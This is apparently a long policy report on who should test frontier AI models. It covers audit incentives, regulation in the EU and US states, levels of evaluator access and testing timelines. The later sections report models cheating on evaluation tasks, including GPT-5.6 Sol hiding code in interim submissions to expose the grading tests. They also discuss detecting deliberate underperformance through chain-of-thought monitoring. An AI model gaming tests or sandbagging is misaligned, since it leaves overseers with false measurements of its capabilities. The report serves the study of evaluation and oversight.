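The best evidence on who should pay the auditor comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

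The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

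The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of these plants without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the two systems.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For soot and other particles in the air, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Auditors reported nearly three quarters of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading is legal without looking suspiciously good, but the engineers found only 19% there.

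The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. The share of readings truly within the limit hardly changed.

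Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so they cannot measure how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, which suggests that this change had an effect of its own. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For example, an auditor with a higher fee and no risk of a repeat visit could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately.

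### How far the trial applies to AI

The trial compared two ways of employing outside auditors, so it supports the case against self-assessment only indirectly. If auditors skew their results to keep a plant's business, the plant's own staff presumably have at least as strong a motive to do so. But the trial also suggests that using outside auditors is not enough by itself. Gujarat's auditors were already third parties, and they misreported on a large scale until someone other than the plants chose them, paid them and checked their work.

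Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang that comes closer to self-assessment. It examined a single credit rating agency, where one team rated complex debts for clients and another team monitored those debts. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the size of the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. This suggests that people in one company can judge the same thing differently because they have different jobs. It also suggests that AI developers have a cheaper partial remedy, which is to separate the people who judge test results from the people responsible for launches.

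Pollution is much easier to measure than dangerous capabilities. An engineer can repeat an auditor's chimney test ten days later, using the same procedure, and check whether the original reading was plausible. AI evaluators have no agreed instrument, so differences between repeat tests of a model would more often reflect honest disagreement and would be weaker proof of misconduct. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder still, because there is no trusted result to compare theirs with.

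Between 34 and 42 audit firms also took part in each year of the trial, and any of them could measure the same pollutants, so the researchers could assign them at random. By contrast, only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming or for help with bioweapons. Duflo and colleagues accept that a small market might encourage honesty, since each auditor has more reputation to lose, but they think recent American history shows that even very concentrated audit markets need oversight to stay reliable.

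Changing who pays would also make little difference to METR, which accepts no payment for its evaluations, although it still depends on developers for access, which can also create pressure. The repeat visit is probably the part of the Gujarat system that would transfer most easily. Someone independent of the developer could rerun a random sample of its tests, and a developer that expected this would have a reason to keep testing after a reassuring result. However, the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator was ready to punish them, so better reports might change AI companies' behaviour less if a bad report has no consequences.

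### Reputation and liability

Defenders of self-assessment reply that developers already have strong reasons to judge honestly, because a company whose model helped cause a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits. In the arithmetic above, reputation and liability raise s, the share of the harm that the company bears, and if s reached 1 the conflict of interest would disappear. Brundage and colleagues agree that competitive, reputational and legal pressures push most leading developers to do some safety testing. They add that such testing is neither universal nor consistent, and that companies such as Meta, Mistral and xAI have been more variable in working with outsiders.

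Reputation depends on what people can see, so missing a dangerous ability doesn't hurt a developer's reputation until someone uses that ability. A company that reports its own safety incidents may even get hostile coverage that a quieter rival avoids. One company's accident can also hurt its careful competitors, as the accident at Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry, so the careless company does not bear all of the damage to reputation. In Gujarat, plants could shop around for a favourable report, which made a reputation for leniency valuable to auditors. But even there, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more.

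Liability has a different weakness, since it takes effect after the harm. A victim has to trace the harm to a particular model and usually has to show that the developer was careless, and the law has not settled how much care a developer owes. Damages are also limited by what the company can pay. If a company worth $500 billion caused $5 trillion of damage, no court could make it pay for more than a tenth. The share s is therefore smallest for the worst disasters, which dangerous capability evaluations exist to prevent.

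Liability would probably work better alongside audits than instead of them. A court could use an audit report to judge what a company knew and whether it had taken reasonable care. Insurers, some of which exclude harm from AI altogether, could use it to set a price. The history of other industries gives little reason to expect reputation and lawsuits to be enough on their own. American drug makers faced both in 1937, when a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people, and the United States did not require approval before a drug went on sale until after those deaths.

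## The case for public authority over testing

In 1938, after the sulfanilamide deaths, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new medicine, and it let officials refuse permission. Supporters of public authority over AI testing want governments to have comparable powers over models with dangerous capabilities. They can agree that outside evaluators have less reason than developers to prefer a reassuring answer. But an evaluator cannot protect the public if the company is free to turn it away or to launch the model despite its warning. Supporters therefore want governments to be able to choose the evaluator, compel access and block a model's release.

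### What voluntary testing leaves to the company

The companies' safety frameworks leave them a lot of freedom over outside testing. Anthropic promises evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible", as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Each company judges what is appropriate or feasible, picks the evaluator, and negotiates which version of the model the evaluator sees, for how long, and what the evaluator may publish.

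The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), a British report on tests of general-purpose models, found that companies' discretion over testing led to inconsistent quality and limited access for evaluators without existing company connections. Some evaluators have gained much better access since then, but they still need the company's consent. If an evaluator refuses to take part because it objects to the terms, the company may be embarrassed, but the model loses a check and the company can look for a more accommodating evaluator.

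According to *Evaluating AI capabilities*, by the campaign group Torchbearer Community, the group's co-founder Gabriel Alfour argues that a trustworthy warning matters only if someone has to act on it, and that no meaningful regulation would yet halt a model because of a test result. Better tests would not solve this problem, even if every evaluator were honest and skilled. Companies may still respond voluntarily, and the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examines the public evidence on whether they do.

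A company can also cite an outside test as if it were an approval. UK AISI considered the science "too nascent" for certification, but a launch announcement that lists respected testers still partly reassures customers and legislators as a certificate would, whatever the testers examined. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card could have this effect, because it cited outside testing that METR had not meant as a compliance check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Drug regulators limit this problem by controlling what a manufacturer may claim about its product, but an AI evaluator can usually only publish a correction.

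Companies responded to such criticism in September 2026 by pledging to let evaluators work inside their offices. The main objection is the title of an article the think tank Brookings published that month, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). To determine whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator inside the office still has to get the right data, run tests that could come out badly for the company, and report enough for other people to judge the conclusion.

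METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in from inside OpenAI, but Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly reach the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An examiner with legal powers could have demanded the missing data but would still have had to analyze the same mass of records, so public authority would solve only part of the problem that Brookings raises.

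### Drugs, airliners and banks

Other industries also rely heavily on companies' own tests, but a public official makes the final decision. The table compares American practice in three of these industries with the situation in AI.

| Product or business | Who appoints the examiner | Who must respond to a bad finding | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The manufacturer, before it can sell the drug | The FDA, by refusing or withdrawing approval |
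| New airliner | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's staff | The manufacturer, before the FAA certifies the design | The FAA, by withholding a certificate or grounding the fleet |
| National bank | The Comptroller of the Currency, a federal official | The bank's management and board | The Comptroller, by ordering changes or closing the bank |
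| Frontier AI model | The developer | The developer, under its own policy | The developer |

Drug makers know their products best, and they run and pay for their own clinical trials. Nobody expects the FDA to repeat those trials, but a manufacturer cannot decide for itself that its evidence is good enough to start selling. The strongest argument for self-assessment, that developers know their models best, is therefore compatible with public authority. A developer could build the tests and draw out the model's abilities, and an official could decide whether the results justified a release.

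A bank hires its own outside accountants, but federal law also lets the Comptroller appoint examiners who can look into all of the bank's affairs. Charnock and colleagues cite that law as a precedent for on-site AI assessments, along with rules for nuclear plants and meat production. The nuclear rule requires a plant's operator to give government inspectors rent-free office space. Unlike an AI company hosting an embedded evaluator, the operator cannot ask the inspectors to leave.

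Aviation is a less encouraging example. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which brought back the conflict of interest that public certification is supposed to remove. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and regulators in many other countries grounded the plane before the FAA did. Still, once the FAA acted, it kept the plane out of service for 20 months without needing Boeing's agreement, and in 2020 Congress gave it more control over the manufacturers' employees who do certification work for it.

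### The law in force in December 2026

The European Union has gone furthest towards public authority over testing. Its AI Act legally requires companies that provide the most advanced models to evaluate them and reduce the most serious risks, known in the Act as systemic risks. The Act does not describe in detail how to do this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that do not must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

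Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, a company that signs must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". These evaluators need relevant expertise and must follow strict security rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The company must also give them adequate access, which can go considerably beyond an ordinary API connection to include the model's chain of thought, the numbers it computes internally, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

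The code exempts a company from outside evaluation if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it makes reasonable efforts and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. According to an online wiki's article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison between models relies partly on benchmark scores. This saves effort when a new model barely differs from an old one, but if the benchmarks miss a new ability, the company may also skip the outside test that could have found it. The exemption for a shortage of evaluators is easier to defend, since a company cannot hire evaluators who are not available, but it removes the outside check where expertise is scarcest.

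The company still chooses the evaluator. An early draft of the code gave a more direct role to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* quotes a passage from the draft on testing before deployment by independent experts, "such as by the AI Office and appropriate third-party evaluators".

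The Act itself provides the public power that the final code lacks. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 93, it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing these rules. However, a company does not need the Commission's approval before it puts a model on sale.

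California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, groups the California act with rules under which developers assess and disclose their own risks. The reporting requirement at least lets readers learn when no outside evaluator tested a model, which a company might otherwise not have disclosed.

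### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but accounts differ on whether it requires outside audits. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that it requires a single independent audit when a developer becomes large enough to fall under the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no audit requirement like Illinois's in New York or California, and Cooley, another law firm, groups the amended New York law with California's. The law firms' reading is more likely to be right, because legislators amended the New York law and the news report may describe an older version.

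Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits every year. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act on July 6, 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028.

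The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes a similar rule on payment. The auditor must have shown competence but needs no licence. The audit provisions do not limit how many consecutive years a developer can use the same firm, and no official assigns auditors or repeats their work. In those respects Illinois has adopted much of the system that failed in Gujarat, but without its rules on requalifying and rotating auditors.

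The access rules are stronger. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises or take no notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials can also ask for the report, but the law entitles them only to a redacted version, so the auditor may know more than the government that enforces the law.

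Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and describes the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model, and the developer still sets its own thresholds. If a company required extra safeguards only when a model could replace the world's leading weapons specialists, an auditor could confirm that the company had followed this policy without asking whether help for a novice should also count. UK AISI thought governments should have a significant role in setting thresholds, and noted that 27 countries and the EU had recognised this at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

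People can easily mistake an audit for an approval. PYMNTS's news article *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* said the law would require the largest companies to prove their most powerful systems safe before releasing them. The law contains no such requirement, and its yearly audits do not have to come before a release. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might deter a company from presenting a narrow test as proof of safety. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

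Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For the smallest company covered, a first penalty would be at most about 0.2% of annual revenue. A large developer could easily afford that, so the public report may put more pressure on it than the fine.

### The accord and the proposals in Washington

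The federal government had set up voluntary arrangements by December 2026 but had not made outside testing compulsory. Under an executive order of June 2, officials prepared a framework in which companies can choose to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August.

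On September 29, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and after release, including in cybersecurity and biology. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members should receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

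The accord is more specific than the phrase "as appropriate" in the companies' frameworks. It also gives the auditor someone to report to other than the managers responsible for a launch. However, the outside auditor examines the company's controls and does not necessarily test a model, and the company's board still decides what to do. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. OpenAI has since presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) considers this claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

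Proposals for binding federal rules were still pending. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic admitted that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

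Unlike the accord, the bill would let the government stop a model, but the government would first have to show that the model was about to cause a catastrophe. Drug regulation puts the burden of proof on the maker, who has to show that a drug is safe enough to sell. Capability tests seldom support a claim as strong as the bill requires. A study might show that novices do better at laboratory work with a model's help, but it cannot show that anyone is about to make a weapon.

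Evaluators' lack of a licence probably matters less than who chooses them and who checks their work. Licensing could keep out incompetent or careless evaluators, but it could also shrink a field that already has too few people, and certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a White House plan that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators. If Congress adopted the plan in that form, Illinois's audit requirement might end before the first audit. SB 315 itself, by contrast, lets developers follow a federal rule instead if that rule requires equivalent independent audits.

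### Can regulators do the job?

Critics doubt that a public agency could keep up with AI developers. The FDA usually takes most of a year to review a new drug, and a leading AI developer can release several models in that time. Long reviews would also delay useful products, including tools for defending computer systems. A rule that applied only to releases would miss models that developers use only internally.

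A regulator could have the power to stop a model without making every model wait for a long review. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could generally start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. An AI law could set a similar deadline, or let officials intervene only when they found a problem. A short deadline would share some of the weaknesses of hurried outside tests, but the regulator could at least ask for more time when results were unclear.

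A regulator can also become too close to the companies it regulates. One commenter on Alfour's *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* pointed out that people also move between Wall Street and the agencies that oversee it, because expertise is rare. Fees from drug companies pay for much of the FDA's review work. A government may welcome reassuring results about AI systems because it buys them and wants its country's companies to succeed. Courts, legislators and public records laws can restrain an agency in ways that do not apply to a private evaluator. But Illinois has exempted unredacted audit reports and reports of serious safety incidents from its freedom of information law, so the public may struggle to tell whether officials are doing their job.

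Regulators can also fail to act in time even when they have the necessary information and power. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supporters of public authority cannot assume that an official who can stop a dangerous model will do so.

The shortage of public experts is a difficulty, but Britain has shown that a government can overcome it. UK AISI built one of the world's largest safety evaluation teams in about a year. A government can also hire private evaluators, as Article 92 allows the European Commission to do. These evaluators would come from the same small group of specialists that companies draw on, but they would work for the government, which could compel the developer to cooperate. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US laws on government purchasing and performance measurement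 already authorize more rigorous evaluation. That authority could help with systems the government buys or uses, but it offers less control over a model that a company keeps for itself.

The most serious objection is that a law might lock in immature methods. If UK AISI is right that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, a regulator has no reliable test to base a licence on. Methods can also go out of date quickly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most standards for managing AI risk were written for narrow systems, before today's general-purpose models existed. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many current practices do not suit AI agents, which act on their own over long periods. A company that had to pass an outdated test might spend its effort on that test and neglect a newer danger.

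Drug regulation began under similar conditions. Congress gave the FDA the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market in 1938, ten years before the streptomycin trial, which many historians regard as the first modern randomised trial. The agency then demanded better evidence as the science improved. An AI law could likewise give officials the power to appoint examiners, obtain data and delay a release, and leave the choice of tests to guidance that officials could revise every few months. Charnock and colleagues suggest a smaller step, in which embedded evaluators would take serious concerns to a government body if the company's own oversight had failed to deal with them.

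Flexible powers also create uncertainty. Without a fixed standard, a developer could not know in advance what evidence would satisfy the regulator, and a court would struggle to judge whether an official had been too strict or too lenient. Legislators could reduce that uncertainty by requiring officials to publish their reasons and by letting developers and members of the public challenge decisions.

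## Whether short testing periods and narrow access change the result

Outside evaluators have often had only a week or two, with ordinary access, to test a model that was about to go on sale. Such a test could miss a dangerous ability that a longer one would find. It could still be enough to judge whether the model is dangerous if the model is so far below the threshold that extra work would not bring it close.

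### The three parts of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how deep an evaluation can go in terms of the access to the model, information about it, and time that a developer can give an evaluator.

Evaluators can have one of three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send requests and read the model's answers, and sometimes its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the numbers the model computes internally and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. White-box access lets them see all of the model's internal calculations and gives them full control over the fine-tuning.

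Even black-box access can vary a lot, because a developer may or may not include a helpful-only version. On two of SecureBio's biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. If a model refuses 60% of a test's questions and gets 80% of the rest right, its raw score is 32%, which looks like ignorance. SecureBio corrects its scores for refusals, but any such correction requires guessing how the model would have done on the questions it refused, which may well be the most dangerous ones. Testing a helpful-only version removes most of this guesswork.

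Grey-box access helps evaluators detect rare successes. A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next piece. If a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly only 5% of the time, an evaluator who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing the correct answer. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can see the 5% directly. This works less well for long tasks with tools, since a model can succeed in many different ways and no single number gives its chance of success. Fine-tuning is probably more useful for those tasks, because it can bring out abilities that instructions alone do not.

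The information a developer gives an evaluator can cover the training data, how the developer will set up the model for customers, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards. It helps the evaluator choose what to test and interpret the results. For example, a low score on virology is easier to believe if the developer removed virology papers from the training data.

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They run the tests they already have because they lack time to design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or repeat the ones that failed.

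The paper combines the three parts into Access Levels (ALs). The table lists what each level includes and which kinds of error an evaluator with those tools could and could not catch.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access with helpful-only versions, checkpoints and chain of thought; basic information; at least 20 business days | Refusals that look like inability; obvious gaps in safeguards; deliberate underperformance that shows in the model's reasoning | Abilities that only further training brings out; hidden behaviour that a rare phrase triggers; flaws in the developer's own tests |
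| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, the safety classifiers' responses and a detailed account of the developer's test methods; at least 20 business days | Abilities that fine-tuning brings out; successes too rare for a small sample; badly designed developer tests | Abilities that neither prompts nor ordinary fine-tuning bring out; mistakes visible only in the developer's full records |
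| AL3 | AL2 plus all internal calculations, custom training methods, and full internal test reports and transcripts; more than 20 business days | Underperformance that leaves no trace in the text; results that the developer misread or reported selectively | Harm from internal use before the evaluation began; safeguards or settings that change afterwards |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models that are significantly more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the outside evaluation. They think companies could offer AL2 now. The evidence for AL3 is weaker. Researchers have used white-box methods to uncover hidden behaviour in open-weight models, but when Charnock and colleagues published their paper in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

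One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who can read output probabilities needs fewer attempts and less time. But an evaluator with only three days can make little use of a detailed account of the training data, and documentation cannot reveal some kinds of hidden behaviour that white-box tools could find.

Deeper access also creates risks and extra work for the developer. An evaluator could work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, and a leaked set of fine-tuning examples could help an attacker. A developer can limit these risks by keeping the model on its own servers, but its staff have to set up and supervise the evaluator's access, often in the busy weeks before a launch.

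### Why more attempts cannot replace better elicitation

A simple model shows how much each kind of access might matter. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, but shows it only if the evaluator finds the right elicitation, such as the right instructions and tools. Let e be the chance that the evaluator finds it. Once the evaluator has it, let p be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt. The chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts is then:

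e × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

Suppose an evaluator has a 50% chance (e) of asking in a way that can work, and each attempt then has a 5% chance (p) of succeeding. With 20 attempts, the evaluator has about a 32% chance of detecting the ability. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to about 50%, and more attempts cannot raise it further because in half of all cases the evaluator is asking in a way that will never work. Raising e to 90% would give about 58% with 20 attempts and 89% with 100. An evaluator with the higher e and 20 attempts is therefore more likely to detect the ability than one with the lower e and any number of attempts.

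A clean result is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability when e is higher. If the evaluator thought before testing that the model was equally likely to have the ability or lack it, then after 100 failures there would still be about a one in three chance that the model had it with e at 50%, and about one in ten with e at 90%.

Extra time helps mainly when evaluators use it to try different methods. An evaluator who spends 60 attempts on one method has about a 48% chance of detecting the ability. Splitting those attempts equally among three methods would raise the chance to about 69%, if each method independently had a 50% chance of being right. That assumption is optimistic because methods often fail for the same reason, and a model that is holding back on purpose might defeat all three. Still, the comparison explains why Charnock and colleagues care about having time to design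 new tests, and why a developer adds little by offering more free usage in the same week.

The formula covers only missed abilities, but poor access can also make a model look too capable. In 2025 METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks, as its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. The agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed manual review. An evaluator with only a few days would be more likely to rely on the automatic score.

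### How much time evaluators have had

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time its own staff and outside testers had for safety testing from months to days. Some people testing o3 had less than a week, according to the newspaper, and one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were not discovered until two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In response to criticism that it tested unfinished versions, OpenAI said these were basically identical to the models it released.

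Automation partly answers the complaint that testing periods are too short. A set of questions that software can mark may now take an afternoon instead of weeks, with no loss in the quality of the result. Automation is a less convincing answer for elicitation, because someone has to notice that a model failed for a trivial reason and then try again. The GPT-4 tester's account is the most direct evidence that longer testing can change a result, though it comes from one anonymous person and concerns a model for which testers had few ready-made methods.

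METR tested o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, that same month. According to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, METR wrote that it had tested the models "in a relatively short time" with only simple tools around them, and that it expected higher scores with more elicitation. METR came close to saying directly that the time available affected the measured ability, but it could not know by how much.

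*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. The table combines some of these periods with the evaluators' own accounts.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | From a week before release | An earlier checkpoint | METR |
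| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | "Relatively short" | Tested with simple agent tools only | Briefly |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks from first checkpoint to release | Reasoning traces and answers to an assurance checklist | miclchen; METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week | A version from before the launch | Charnock and colleagues |
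| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint 15 days before release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not given in METR's summary | Final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, raw chain of thought and non-public information | METR |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | API access, five tasks | METR |

Only the GPT-5 evaluation comes close to 20 business days, and the table shows no steady improvement. METR had half as much time with Opus 5.5 as with GPT-5 a year earlier. Many models are missing. METR's list of evaluation reports has nothing between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of seven months in which several important models came out. METR did review some of Anthropic's risk documents during that time.

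Whether a week of testing is too short depends on the model. METR tested GPT-4.5 with agent software tuned for o1, and this may have lowered GPT-4.5's performance. But METR found that GPT-4.5 performed between GPT-4o and o1, which were both already public, and this agreed with OpenAI's results. Better elicitation would have had to improve GPT-4.5 enormously for the test to have missed a catastrophic ability. The same week of testing would be much less reassuring for a model close to a dangerous capability threshold.

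### What METR could learn about GPT-5

The GPT-5 evaluation illustrates what more generous access can add. METR considered three threats: that the model could automate AI research, copy itself and survive without human help, or sabotage the people using it. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*.

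A low score like that is reassuring only if the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't. The review also found many cases of cheating. METR's other research that summer gives some reason to trust this method. When a model had to reason in text to use a clue, its chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that it had used the clue. Simple tricks that need no written reasoning would be easier to hide.

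METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" about matters METR could not observe from outside. OpenAI confirmed, for example, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

None of this would have changed the time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but the reasoning and the checklist ruled out some of the ways it could have been badly wrong, so it supported a stronger conclusion. But METR had to take OpenAI's answers largely on trust. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators often cannot verify the information they receive. At AL3, they could compare the answers with internal reports and transcripts.

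METR's test of Opus 5.5 a year later was narrower. METR called it preliminary and did not try to judge whether the model had any particular tendency to misbehave. The tasks included the contest in training small models quickly and a collection of conceptual arguments that test reasoning about abstract questions. Tests of a model cannot by themselves show whether AI had already sped up research inside Anthropic, because that depends on how staff use the model and what else slows them down.

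### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR more access and information for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol than most outside evaluators had received. METR could use the final checkpoint, so there was no doubt that it had tested the right model. It also had a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer safeguards, and could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up the model in Codex, its software for coding agents, which should have helped with elicitation. It also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's earlier study of risks inside AI companies. By the standards of Charnock and colleagues, METR's access to the model was still black-box, but METR had many things whose absence had weakened earlier tests.

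METR then ran its usual set of software tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model could submit work in progress before its final answer, and it hid code in those submissions that revealed the tests METR would later use to grade it.

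METR's three estimates, which ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, differ so much because each depends on an assumption that nobody could check. Counting a cheat as a failure assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes it could have. The lowest estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and the highest is well beyond the range in which METR thinks its tasks give reliable results.

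Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a very capable model. METR then had to estimate performance on long tasks mostly from short ones, which is why the upper end of the interval around its 71-hour estimate was 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Good access helped METR discover this problem but did not solve it. More time might have helped. METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so it could have closed the loopholes, rewritten the instructions and run the tasks again. It would then have had to check whether the model had stopped cheating or was cheating in ways that were harder to spot. Longer and better tasks would also help, but evaluators need to build those before a model arrives.

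METR therefore used OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to reach its final judgment that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion seems reasonable, since full automation would require much more than skill at software tasks. But it relied partly on the developer's own scores, and a trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when an outside check would matter most. As models get closer to the thresholds, evaluators will be less able to rely on this kind of argument.

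### Risks that begin before release

A longer test before release still comes at the end of a model's development, when the company's staff may already have used the model for months to write code, run experiments and train other models. In a January 2025 post, METR argued that testing before deployment is not an adequate way to manage the risk because AI models can be dangerous before the public gets them.

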